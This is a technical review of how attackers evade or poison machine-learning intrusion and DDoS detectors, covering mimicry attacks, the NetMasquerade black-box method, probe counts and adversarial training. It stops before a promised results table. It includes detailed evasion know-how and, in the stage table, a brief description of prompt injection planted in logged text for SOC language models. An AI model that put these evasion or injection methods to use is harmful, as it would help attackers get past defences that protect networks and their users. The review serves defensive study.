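# Protecting AI-based anomaly detection and DDoS defence against manipulation

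## How automated detection and DDoS defence work, and where attackers can reach them

An intrusion detection system is software that watches computers, or the traffic between them, for signs of attack. Early systems compared activity with rules that experts wrote, while many current ones use models that learn from recorded data. A detector is any software that scores network or system activity and flags what looks hostile or unusual. It can run on a single machine or watch a network link. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) gives two reasons to watch the link: a network detector can catch an attack before it reaches a machine, and it needs access only to the traffic, not an installation on every device.

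Detectors also guide the defence against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target so that legitimate users cannot reach it. In DDoS defence, the detector's output often goes straight to a filter that drops traffic without human approval.

This makes detectors worth attacking. Corona, Giacinto and Roli (2013), in *Adversarial attacks against intrusion detection systems*, pointed out that a detection system is part of the infrastructure it protects, so attackers may target it too. Machine learning gives them more opportunity, because outsiders partly control both the traffic a model learns from and the traffic it then judges. Poisoning attacks, which corrupt the data a detector learns from, predate the current wave of AI. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first ones to 2006, when they targeted software that generated signatures for computer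 worms.

### From packet to decision

Suppose a shopper's phone sends a packet to an online shop. A sensor on the shop's link, or at a protection company in front of it, copies the whole packet or only its header, and records the arrival time. The header contains the source and destination addresses, the packet's length and the port numbers that identify the service. Busy links carry too much traffic to copy in full, so sensors there often keep a small sample. Most web traffic is also encrypted, so a detector without the keys has to rely on the header and arrival time.

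The system then groups the packet with related ones into a single record called a flow, which covers all packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection or short period. From each flow it computes features, the measured properties that a model receives as input, such as the number of packets, their average size and the delay between them. *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* (Apostu, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) describes models that instead take single packets, time series of total traffic, or graphs of which machines exchange data with which. The choice of input affects security because a model cannot raise an alarm over a property that none of its features measure.

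A model turns the features into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. If the operator lowers the threshold, the detector catches more attacks but also flags more shoppers. Depending on how the operator has set it up, the system may then write a log entry or alert the security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that review alerts and respond to attacks. It may also slow the flow down or block it. Apostu and colleagues report that blocking in DDoS defence usually means firewall rules, which people still often write by hand for the attack in progress, although researchers have begun to generate them with AI.

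The shopper's packet may also affect detection weeks later, when the model is retrained. Normal activity changes as a business adds services or customers, and this drift makes a learned model outdated even without an attack. Operators therefore retrain on recent traffic. If the system classified the shopper's flow as harmless, the new training data may include it as an example of normal traffic.

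### Signatures, classifiers and anomaly detectors

A signature rule describes a known attack by an exact pattern, such as a byte sequence or a combination of header values that ordinary software never produces. Signature rules are fast, and an analyst can see why one fired, but they miss any attack for which nobody has written a rule. This is why *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* stresses that detectors built on expert knowledge need continuous updating. An attacker who obtains a rule can alter the attack until it no longer matches, or send harmless traffic that does match to set off alarms at will.

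Classifiers replace handwritten rules with a boundary learned from examples. Developers collect flows, label each one as attack or harmless, and train a model to separate the two. Most research on AI for DDoS detection uses this approach, according to Apostu and colleagues. The model can recognise attack variations that no rule covers, provided they resemble something in the training data.

An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks. It learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. The learned description of normal activity is the baseline, and in the simplest version it consists of an average μ and a typical spread σ for every feature. The anomaly score of a new flow x is then its distance from the centre, with each feature measured in units of its own spread:

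s(x) = √( Σᵢ ((xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² )

The detector raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold.

As an invented example, suppose normal flows on a link average 50 packets per second with a spread of 10, and 800 bytes per packet with a spread of 100, and the alarm threshold is a score of 3. A hostile flow arrives at 90 packets per second and 600 bytes per packet. It lies four spreads from the centre on the first feature and two on the second, so its score is √(16 + 4), or about 4.5, and the detector raises an alarm. The attacker then slows the flow to 65 packets per second and pads the packets to 700 bytes. The score drops to about 1.8 and the flow passes. Changing an attack so that a detector already in use classifies it as harmless is called evasion.

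The attacker could instead leave the attack traffic unchanged and shift the baseline, which is called poisoning. If enough unusual traffic gets into the training data to move the average rate to 70 and its spread to 15, the original flow scores about 2.4 and also passes. Both methods cause the same missed alarm in this toy case, but they leave different traces because the first changes one flow, while poisoning changes how the detector scores every later flow.

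Neural networks often use reconstruction error instead of distance. The network compresses a flow's features into a few numbers, then rebuilds the features from them. The score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt copy, ‖x − x̂‖². A network trained only on normal flows rebuilds them more accurately than unusual ones, so unusual flows tend to score higher. This method has the same weakness as distance-based scoring because the score still depends on features that the sender controls and on a baseline learned from traffic.

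Anomaly detectors can also make mistakes when nobody is manipulating them, because they look for unusual activity, which is not the same as hostile activity. They may flag a sale that triples the shop's visitors and miss an intruder who copies files at the pace of an office worker.

### DDoS attacks and the case for automatic response

*Modern DDoS Threats and Countermeasures* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides the preparation of a DDoS attack into recruiting devices, generating traffic and coordinating it. Recruitment yields a botnet, a set of hijacked devices controlled by one attacker. Weak passwords make recruitment easy. In one experiment the paper reviews, a decoy that imitated poorly secured household devices recorded 481,521 attempts to download malware. During coordination, the attacker can adjust the pattern and volume of each bot's traffic to avoid detection, so manipulating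 detectors is already an ordinary part of DDoS attacks.

In the simplest attack, bots send the target as much traffic as they can, often over UDP, a protocol that requires no handshake before data flows. The target can fail before it runs out of bandwidth. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026), which reports figures from the security company NETSCOUT, describes firewalls and load balancers that exhaust their processing resources while the link still has room. Defenders therefore measure attacks in packets and requests per second as well as bits per second. Apostu and colleagues treat protocol attacks as a separate category. These attacks exploit weaknesses in how equipment implements a protocol, which burdens the target with computation as well as traffic.

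Reflection attacks use innocent servers as relays. The attacker sends the servers small queries with the victim's address forged as the source (spoofing), so they send their replies to the victim. When the replies are much larger than the queries, the attack is also an amplification attack. Replies over CLDAP, a directory protocol that runs over UDP, are tens to hundreds of times the size of the query, according to Cloudflare (2026). The packets that reach the victim come from legitimate servers, which complicates any defence that blocks addresses.

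Application-layer attacks send requests that a web server or database has to process, such as page loads or searches. A single attack request can be identical to a customer's. The attack is recognisable from the number of requests, their timing and their similarity to one another, but a botnet can spread the requests across many addresses.

Spreading an attack out also works against detectors at the network layer. In carpet bombing, attackers distribute a flood over many destination addresses, so that traffic to each one stays below its detection threshold while the total overwhelms the shared network. NETSCOUT reports that carpet bombing made up 4.54% of attacks in the first half of 2026, up from 3.97% a year earlier.

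The mix of attack methods also changes quickly. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for what it says is more than 20% of the web, saw CLDAP attacks grow by 580% from the first to the second quarter of 2026, making them the third most common type. Cloudflare (2026) found that they fell to 0.05% of attacks in the third quarter. A classifier trained on attacks from the second quarter would have faced a rather different mix in the third.

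Operators let software respond to DDoS attacks because the attacks are frequent and usually brief. In the first half of 2026, Cloudflare stopped 23.2 million network-layer attacks, about 5,343 an hour. Of these, 96.62% stayed under 500 megabits per second, though the company estimates that 100 megabits per second is enough to overwhelm a server. Most were also short, with 90.60% ending in under ten minutes. Cloudflare concludes that people have no practical window to intervene, because an attack is over by the time an alert reaches an analyst.

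Cloudflare sells automatic protection, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, which needs some qualification. If 90.60% of attacks ended within ten minutes, then roughly 2.2 million in that half-year did not. NETSCOUT found that only 3.1% of attacks lasted a minute or less. One botnet attack in August 2026 ran for 49.7 hours. People have time to adjust the defence during an attack that long. But a service can fail in the first minute, when nobody knows how long the attack will last, so the case for an automatic first response holds even for long attacks.

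It is strongest for the largest attacks. As of early December 2026, the largest disclosed attack by bandwidth appears to be one that reached 31.4 terabits per second and lasted 35 seconds. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* (2026) describes how the company's systems detected and stopped it without human help, and The Hacker News dates it to November 2025. The attack came from Aisuru-Kimwolf, a botnet made up mainly of infected Android televisions, which Cloudflare estimates at one to four million devices. Akamai, another protection company, attributes peaks of more than 14 billion packets and 300 million web requests per second to the same family of botnets. An earlier attack, of 29.7 terabits per second, randomised various packet attributes to try to get past defences, but Cloudflare says it failed.

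Since then, the largest attacks have become rarer while the total has kept rising. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) gives counts of 10.0, 13.2 and 18.2 million for the first three quarters of 2026, while attacks above one terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third. Cloudflare suggests that police action against four large botnets may explain the fall. The timing fits poorly, because the takedowns came in March and attacks of that size rose more than sixfold in the next quarter.

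Automation on this scale can leave staff unaware of a large attack, which matters for any kind of manipulation. In early 2025 attackers ran an 18-day campaign of about 13.5 million attacks against Cloudflare and its customers. Cloudflare's staff discovered the campaign only while preparing their quarterly report, because the systems had handled it. Cloudflare presents this as proof that the defence works well, and it is fair evidence of that. But it also means the systems made millions of blocking decisions without anyone looking at the pattern they formed. Mistakes in those decisions could go unnoticed in the same way, unless customers complained or someone measured them separately.

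### Why most alarms can be false

The quality of a detector depends on both the share of attacks it catches and its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless activity it wrongly flags. Suppose a network carries 10 million flows a day, of which 1,000 are hostile. A detector that catches 99% of the hostile flows and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% would correctly flag 990 flows a day and wrongly flag about 10,000.

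The detector raises 990 correct alarms. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,000 harmless flows, which makes about 10,000 false alarms. Of roughly 11,000 alarms, then, only 9% are real. In general, with b for the share of flows that are hostile, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate:

share of alarms that are real = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

Few of the alarms are real because b is only one in ten thousand here. Even if the detector caught every attack, only about 9% of alarms would be real. Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more, because about half of the alarms would be real at a rate of 0.01%, and about nine in ten at 0.001%.

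At one minute per alarm, a SOC needs about 183 hours to review 11,000 alarms, or 23 people working eight-hour shifts, and most of the alarms are false. If the system blocks connections instead of raising alarms, the same errors cut off 10,000 legitimate connections a day.

If nine in ten flows are hostile during a flood, the same detector with the same error rates is right in more than 99.9% of its alarms. Automatic blocking is therefore much easier to justify during an attack than in normal traffic, and a sensible design treats the two situations differently. Such a design also gives attackers a reason to make normal traffic look like an attack.

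Published results seldom show how a detector would perform on this test. Apostu and colleagues complain that researchers often report detection rates of 99% for models overfitted to the available datasets, while DDoS attacks remain very effective in practice. According to NIST, anomaly detection needs very low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms, and trying to meet these demands together leaves models susceptible to manipulation.

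### What attackers want, and how much they know

NIST sorts attacks on predictive models by the property they damage: availability, integrity (the attacker makes the model give the output they want) or privacy. Sorting them by what goes wrong afterwards can be more useful to a network defender.

The attacker's obvious aim is to make the detector miss an attack, and both evasion and poisoning can achieve this. A backdoor is a special case of poisoning in which the model learns a hidden rule from the poisoned data that makes it err whenever a chosen pattern appears.

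Attackers may also aim to cause false alarms. A single false alarm is a nuisance, but repeated ones lead staff to distrust the detector, and they may raise the threshold or switch off the rule that keeps firing. An attack can then go undetected without being disguised.

When a defence acts automatically, an attacker can try to trigger a harmful response. For example, the attacker can send hostile-looking traffic that spoofs a customer's address, so that the defence blocks the customer. This denies the customer service with far less traffic than a flood would take.

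The last aim is to overload analysts or software. Analysts can review only so many alarms, and they can easily miss a real one among thousands. NIST also describes energy-latency attacks, in which an attacker disrupts a model's availability just by sending it queries. When a defence breaks down, it either lets all traffic through (fails open) or blocks it all (fails closed), depending on how the operator configured it. An attacker who knows the setting can cause that outcome deliberately.

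The feasibility of these attacks depends on what the attacker knows. The most extreme case is full access to the model, its parameters and its training data, which NIST calls white-box. Few outsiders have this access, but researchers assume it because it reveals the worst case. A related but more plausible case is the adaptive attacker, who knows which defence is in place and designs the attack against it.

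An attacker's access to a detector can fall anywhere between full and none. The attacker may know which features the detector computes but not how it weighs them, or may have traffic similar to its training data. NIST highlights knowledge of the features as important in cybersecurity, where systems extract features before passing data to a model. An attacker with this partial access can train a substitute model, find changes to traffic that evade it, and try the same changes on the real target. These changes often work on the target too, because different models tend to learn similar decision boundaries.

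A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and learns only from how it responds. Some black-box attackers receive the model's score, which shows whether their last change helped. Most people who attack a network see only whether their traffic gets through. Even that can be enough in principle. NIST reports that recent methods evade classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure covers machine-learning classifiers in general, and a network is harder to experiment on. Each probe can end up in a log, a lost packet looks the same from outside as a blocked one, and a detector that only alerts its staff gives the sender no feedback.

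### Where manipulation enters

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) starts from the finding that tiny changes to the input can mislead machine-learning methods. On a network, the input is only one of the places an attacker can reach.

| Stage | What the system does | How an attacker can interfere |
|---|---|---|
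| Collection | Copies or samples packets | Forge source addresses; send more than the sensor can record |
| Grouping | Joins packets into flows | Spread one attack over many sources or destinations |
| Features | Measures sizes, counts and delays | Shape the traffic to resemble normal activity |
| Score | Compares the flow with what the model learned | Probe to find out what passes; use a backdoor's pattern; exhaust the model's computing time |
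| Threshold | Turns the score into a decision | Stay just below it; provoke false alarms until staff raise it |
| Action | Alerts, slows or blocks | Make legitimate users look hostile |
| Review | Analysts or language models read the alerts | Bury the real alarm; plant instructions in logged text |
| Retraining | Updates the model on recent data | Poison the data |

The entry on planted instructions is the newest. SOCs now use language models to read telemetry (the logs, measurements and alerts that systems record about their own activity), and some logged fields contain text that an outsider chose. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in such data so that the model follows it as an instruction.

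An attacker who can only send traffic has some influence over everything listed in the table, though more over some rows than others. Shaping a flow takes no special access. Poisoning by outside traffic works only if the system retrains on what it observes, and it is harder where people check the labels or choose the training data. Altering the model's parameters or code directly requires an insider or a compromised supplier. A backdoor takes the most patience because the attacker must first reach the training data, then wait until the retrained model is in service before sending traffic that carries the pattern.

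## Disguising an attack as normal traffic

In the worked example above, an attacker evaded a two-feature detector by slowing a flow and padding its packets. That example left out most of the difficulty, which is that attackers cannot set features directly. They have to find packets that produce the right features and still carry out the attack.

### Evasion as a constrained problem

Han, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, treat this as an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified form, t is the original attack traffic and t̂ a changed version of it. The function E computes features from traffic, C turns features into a score, and h is the alarm threshold. The attacker looks for a t̂ that meets three conditions:

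C(E(t̂)) < h

t̂ ∈ M(t)

cost(t̂, t) ≤ B

The first condition means that the detector raises no alarm. In the second, M(t) contains every version of the traffic that obeys the network protocols and still has the effect of the original attack. B is the limit on the time, bandwidth or other resources the attacker can use for the disguise.

Without the second condition, the attacker could easily evade detection by sending the same traffic as a shopper. Without the third, the attacker could often succeed by spreading the attack over months. In their more generous setting, Han and colleagues let the attacker add one packet for every two original ones and take up to five times the original duration. If the original attack differs enough from the baseline, no version within such limits will pass as normal, however well the attacker searches for one.

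An outside attacker seldom knows E and C exactly, and so usually searches for the disguise on a substitute model.

### Why editing a table is easier than changing traffic

Many researchers test detectors by editing the table of features and never touch a packet. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves each hostile flow x a share ε of the way towards μ, the average harmless flow:

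x′ = x + ε(μ − x)

The test then corrects impossible values, such as negative sizes or fractional packet counts. At ε = 1, all attacks would match the average harmless flow, so the study treats only ε values up to 0.7 as valid. It warns that even then, a real attacker may be unable to produce the edited flow. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) makes smaller changes, of at most 0.1 on a normalised scale, but acknowledges the same limitation.

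An attacker cannot simply calculate the packets needed to produce a chosen set of features, because many packet sequences share the same average size and some combinations of features match no sequence at all. Features also depend on one another. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) gives the example of time, bytes and packet count, where changing one can affect the others. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) introduced the term "side-effect features" for such unintended changes.

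Changing one feature of a flow can alter another, which can undo the disguise. Suppose the hostile flow from the earlier example has 1,000 packets. It lasts about 11 seconds at its original 90 packets per second, and about 15 when slowed to 65. With two features, the slowed and padded flow scored 1.8, below the alarm threshold of 3. If the detector also measures duration, with a normal average of 10 seconds and a spread of 2, the original flow still scores about 4.5, but the disguised one now scores 3.2 and triggers an alarm because slowing it down also made it longer. The attacker can bring the duration back to 10 seconds by ending the flow after 650 packets, but the same attack then takes about 1.5 times as many flows.

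*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises the 2019 framework, which sets four kinds of constraint on realistic attacks. The attacker must be able to make the change, the attack must still work afterwards, the change must survive preprocessing, such as a filter that discards malformed packets, and the result must look plausible. Tests on edited tables don't enforce many of these constraints, so their success rates systematically overestimate what an attacker could achieve.

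Table-based tests can also overstate a detector's robustness. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* assumes that a model which withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand weaker attackers. This follows only if both can make the same changes. A sender who inserts a few packets may shift several features well beyond the small range the test allows, so a detector can pass the test and still miss real attack traffic.

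### What a sender can and cannot control

| Feature | What the sender can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between packets | Wait longer | Connections time out, and the attack slows down |
| Packet size | Pad packets or add larger ones | Networks cap packet size, and some changes break the attack |
| Packet count | Add filler or split the work over more flows | Filler uses bandwidth, and extra flows raise other counts |
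| Header fields | Vary a few of them | They must fit the protocol and the connection |
| The target's replies | Influence them through requests | The target and the network determine their size and timing |
| Totals at the target | Send less | Other people's traffic counts too, and a flood needs a high total |

Han and colleagues keep the original attack packets in order and change only their timing. They then add filler packets that the sensor records but the target ignores. The filler must belong to the same connection as the attack packets to affect that connection's features, and it must not break the connection or provoke a reply. A sensor that discards whatever the target would discard removes much of the attacker's freedom to add filler, but this requires knowing how the target handles unusual packets.

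In *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020), black-box attacks that changed only time-based features evaded neural-network detectors up to 35.7% of the time. Live traffic is harder to disguise than recorded traffic because the attacker cannot change packets already sent. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes a later method that predicts how a flow's features will develop and chooses each change as the flow proceeds. It evaded most of the classifiers its developers tested at least 64.2% of the time.

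An attacker has the least control over features that combine traffic from many senders. Han and colleagues found that unrelated traffic can disrupt their disguise only on features grouped by destination. They consider this a minor limitation because the main detector they tested has no features grouped by destination alone. The finding is a reason for defenders to include such features in their detectors.

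### From mimicry to learned detectors

Hiding an attack inside normal behaviour is an older idea than today's detectors. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied intrusion detectors that monitor system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system. One such detector, pH, recorded which runs of six consecutive calls occurred in normal use and treated any other run as anomalous.

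Let A be the set of call sequences that the detector accepts and M the set that achieves the attacker's goal. An undetected attack then exists exactly when the two sets overlap:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

M is larger than it first appears, because an attacker can pad a sequence with calls that have no effect. Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call can serve as padding. They trained pH on two days of downloads from a file server and confirmed that it detected an existing attack. At first, their search program found no version of the attack that could evade pH, because three of the attack's steps never appeared in the baseline. They replaced those steps with others that would cause similar harm and, within a few hours, had a sequence with no anomalous runs.

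They checked this sequence against the learned baseline but did not build a working attack from it. Still, a stricter threshold would not catch the sequence, because it contains no anomalies and so passes at any setting.

Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006), in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, applied mimicry to network traffic. They targeted PAYL, an anomaly detector that learned how often each byte value occurs in normal packets. They re-encoded the attack and padded it until its byte frequencies resembled those of ordinary web traffic. They assumed that the attacker knows which kind of detector is in use and already controls a machine that normally communicates with the target.

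The experiment gave the detector 14 days of web traffic, about 4.4 million packets. The attacker needed only 8 to 40 packets to learn a usable imitation of the baseline for a given packet length. The attacker's task is easier because the detector has to describe the whole range of normal traffic, while the attacker only has to imitate a small part of it. Even with a threshold low enough to flag a tenth of normal packets, the attack could evade detection as five packets of 730 bytes each. Counting pairs of bytes describes traffic in more detail but barely helped, because normal traffic also varies more on that measure, which forced the threshold up.

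Encryption has since made byte frequencies much less informative, and many current detectors rely on packet sizes and timing. Han and colleagues attacked this kind of detector by changing traffic. Their main target was Kitsune, an anomaly detector that uses reconstruction error. They disguised six recorded attacks and measured what share of the hostile packets Kitsune had originally caught then got past it. They did this first for an attacker who knew Kitsune's features and then for one who knew none of them.

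| Attack | Passed, all features known | Passed, no features known |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet scanning | 99.4% | 83.5% |
| Fuzzing (sending malformed input to find flaws) | 98.7% | 82.7% |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 35.6% |
| SSDP flood | 78.5% | 53.2% |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| DDoS | 55.9% | 33.1% |

The paper's main result, more than 97% evasion in half the cases, is from the first column. Attackers could plausibly have that level of knowledge, because developers often publish the features their detectors use, but the port scan shows that evasion can depend heavily on it.

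DDoS traffic was the hardest to disguise. Its original anomaly scores were many orders of magnitude higher than those of the other attacks, so much of it could not be disguised within the budget. Evasion also depended on the model. With the same features and DDoS traffic, it ranged from 18% against an isolation forest, which scores points by how easily they separate from the rest, to 80% against a support vector machine, a standard classifier.

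### NetMasquerade: learning from pass or fail

*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NetMasquerade, a system for a black-box attacker whose only feedback is whether traffic gets through.

NetMasquerade has two parts. The first is a model of ordinary internet traffic, trained on public recordings to capture which packet sizes and delays tend to occur together. The second selects where in a hostile flow a change would help most. At each step it either alters the delay before one packet or inserts a filler packet, using values from the traffic model that would be normal at that point. Penalties discourage unnecessary changes and changes that weaken the attack. In the tests, NetMasquerade made at most ten changes per flow.

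Liu and colleagues replayed twelve kinds of attack, including scans, floods, botnet traffic and encrypted web attacks, against six detectors. Across what they count as 80 scenarios, they report a success rate (the share of hostile flows the detector missed) of over 96.65%, which matches the average over the six detectors. The lowest single result was 74.75%, for spam against a neural network. For Kitsune, the paper gives 99.1% in the text but 91.8% in the results table, and only the lower figure fits the reported average.

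NetMasquerade succeeds far more often than simpler methods. Random changes to timing succeeded in only 11% to 22% of cases, depending on the detector. Han and colleagues' 2020 method averaged 27% to 58% against the five detectors whose features it was not given. So NetMasquerade succeeds because its changes are well chosen, not because any irregularity would defeat these detectors.

Against Kitsune, NetMasquerade disguised 82% of an SSDP flood, close to the 78.5% that the 2020 method achieved on the same type of attack when the attacker knew the detector's features. The twelve attacks used to test NetMasquerade did not include the DDoS recording that was hard to disguise in the 2020 study, so the results do not show that that recording is now easy to disguise.

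All of this depends on probing. The attacker sends test flows with the same sizes and delays as the planned attack but harmless content, and takes a reply from the target as a sign that the flow passed. Against one detector, the method reached 36% of its final success rate after 200 probes, 70% after 500 and 89% after 1,000. It usually settled after 1,000 to 2,000 probes, though some harder cases took more.

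Probing works only against a detector that blocks traffic, because the blocking gives the attacker feedback. DDoS defence can hardly do without automatic blocking, however. Liu and colleagues assume that the defence drops or slows hostile traffic without blocking its source, because many legitimate users may share one address. If the defence does block sources, the attacker can lose an address with each failed probe, which would hurt someone with a few machines much more than the owner of a large botnet.

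Misleading feedback weakens the attack but does not stop it. When the researchers made 5% of the answers wrong, the success rate fell by about six percentage points on average. At 30% it fell further but did not collapse. The researchers also argue that the attack uses too few probes to trigger common scan alarms. However, the number of probes alone may understate the attacker's risk of being detected. Early probes tend to fail, and a defender could look for a series of similar flows that the detector first blocks and later accepts.

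NetMasquerade also assumes that the detector does not inspect packet contents (payloads). It does not change the payloads of attack packets, so a system that can read and recognise them may still catch the attack. If the traffic is encrypted, the system needs the keys to read it, which a company has on its own web servers but rarely elsewhere on its network.

The last assumption is that the detector stays the same while the attacker learns. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical when models keep changing, and criticises earlier reviews for ignoring this. NetMasquerade needs no inside knowledge, which answers part of the paper's general argument but not the point about changing models. Its developers themselves suggest randomising the detector's decisions as a defence. Retraining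 a model once a month would offer little protection, because NetMasquerade took about an hour to learn to evade a detector on the researchers' server, after about 75 hours of preparation that an attacker can do in advance.

The researchers also replayed public recordings against research systems, one at a time, rather than attacking a detector in commercial use. Published studies of black-box attacks on image classifiers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that such attacks work less well on live cloud services. Attacks on network detectors may also work less well in live use, although nobody has published a comparable test of NetMasquerade.

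### What disguise costs a DDoS attacker

An intruder stealing files can often work slowly, but a flood has to send packets at a high rate to do damage. When Han and colleagues replayed their disguised attacks, the scans still found the same devices, but the floods lost bandwidth because the packets were further apart in time. At the larger of the slowdowns they allowed, a flood would take five times as long to send the same packets, so the attacker would need five times as many machines to restore the original rate.

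Large botnets have machines to spare. Suppose 2 million devices each send 25 web requests per second. A browser can briefly exceed that rate when it loads a page with many images, so no single device stands out. Together they deliver

2,000,000 × 25 = 50,000,000 requests per second.

Disguising the attack still reduces its volume. If a botnet of that size produced the peak of 300 million requests per second that Akamai reported, each device would average 150 requests per second. Limiting each device to 25 would cut the volume by five sixths, but the remaining 50 million requests per second would still overwhelm most websites.

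A limit on each source cannot solve this. If a shop can handle 100,000 requests per second, a limit that protects it from 2 million devices would allow each source only one request every 20 seconds, and no customer could use the site. Such limits work well against small botnets. To reach 50 million requests per second with 10,000 devices, an attacker would need 5,000 per second from each, which is easy to spot.

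The total traffic at the target is much harder to disguise. If the shop normally receives 2,000 requests per second, 50 million requests per second is 25,000 times the usual load. To keep the increase to 10%, each of the 2 million devices could send only one request every 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, which would do no harm. A large flood therefore cannot satisfy the constraint that total traffic look normal.

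An attacker can narrow this advantage by choosing requests that use unusually large amounts of server resources, so that a modest number is enough, or by sending short pulses that don't stand out in averages over longer periods. Against carpet bombing, the defender has to add up traffic across the whole network.

A defender also cannot tell from a high total which requests to drop. A sale can raise the total too, though a 25,000-fold rise would be implausible, and during an attack real customers are mixed in with the bots. The defender then has to look for what the bots have in common. This may be easier when the disguise is sophisticated, because producing it takes a lot of computing power. NetMasquerade produced about 4,200 disguised packets per second on a server with a data-centre graphics processor, which a hijacked television does not have. An attacker would probably have to prepare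 disguised flows in advance and reuse them on many devices, and the copies would resemble one another.

### What real attackers do

Evasion works well in experiments, but *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) found little sign that attackers use it routinely. Many academic attacks depend on gradients, which show which small change to an input would alter a model's score most. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from such methods.

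They then examined a working detector of phishing websites, pages that imitate legitimate ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples. Most differed from anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades and still worked.

Apruzzese and colleagues mainly explain this by arguing that attackers choose the method that reaches their goal with the fewest resources, usually a simple one. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Probing is also harder on working systems than in a laboratory. Facebook's spam defence, for example, does not respond instantly and has several layers, the first of which are meant to stop bulk attempts. NetMasquerade,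 by contrast, was tested against six detectors, each on its own.

Their evidence is limited, and they answer their own question about whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". All of their cases concern phishing or spam. The 9,000 samples were ones that the detector found doubtful, so they exclude the pages it confidently accepted as harmless, where the best disguises would be. Even if real attackers don't compute gradients, they could still use automated evasion, because NetMasquerade needs no gradients from its target.

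MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry called *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*. PromptRiskDB's copy classes the case as an incident and reports that adversarial examples turned up in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. This detector closely resembles the one that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, so the case and their paper may not be independent evidence. The two are compatible despite an apparent contradiction, because someone can design a page by hand to mislead a model, without the optimisation that the academic literature describes.

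Evidence from DDoS attacks supports the same conclusion. The attackers behind the 29.7-terabit flood described earlier were clearly trying to avoid detection, but they did so by randomising their packets, which is closer to the random changes that did poorly in the NetMasquerade tests than to NetMasquerade itself.

For quieter attacks, a lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that they don't happen, because successful evasion produces no alarm. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. They could do this only because recipients noticed and reported the messages. A flood that gets past a detector is also noticeable, because it slows the service down, but there may be nobody to notice a disguised intrusion.

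## Making a detector harder to evade

To succeed, a disguised attack must score below the alarm threshold, still do its damage and require no more resources than the attacker has. Defenders can train the model so that fewer disguised attacks score below the threshold. They can also make a disguise harder to find, by relying on features that are difficult to imitate or by disrupting the attacker's search. Most of these protections reduce accuracy, slow the system or increase false alarms, and some appear more effective in a paper's headline figure than in its detailed results.

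### Training on manipulated attacks

In adversarial training, developers train a model on manipulated examples with their correct labels. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, give the usual objective:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

x stands for a flow's features, y for its correct label and f_θ for the model, whose parameters are θ. L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner part looks for the change δ that misleads the model most without moving any feature by more than ε. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the resulting error, averaged (E) over the training data. In practice, the training program takes one batch of flows at a time, searches for a damaging change to each flow, then updates the model on both the original and altered versions. Nasir and colleagues' search takes ten steps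 per flow, which makes training several times slower. The finished detector can run as fast as before, because the search happens only during training.

The objective comes from research on images, where a small change to every pixel still gives a valid image. Small changes to network traffic can make it invalid. Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Hardening machine learning denial of service (DoS) defences against adversarial attacks*, pointed out that a header flag can only be 0 or 1, so adding a small constant to it makes no sense. They altered attack packets using rules that respect such limits, which lowered the scores of smart-home detectors by up to 47.2 percentage points. Adversarial training then improved the scores.

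In *GADoT*, Abdelaty, Scott-Hayward and colleagues (2022) trained a DDoS detector on attack traffic with large changes instead of small ones. They generated imitation traffic with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one produces imitations and the other is trained to distinguish them from real data. They trained the GAN only on harmless traffic. For each feature, they copied the attack flows and replaced that feature's values with ones from the imitation traffic. In one more copy, they padded short flows with imitation packets. All the copies kept the label "attack".

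They tested the result on floods of connection requests and web requests, altering the packets themselves rather than a table of features. For comparison, they trained the same detector on small changes calculated from its gradients, and on values copied from real harmless flows. The table gives the share of hostile flows that each version missed.

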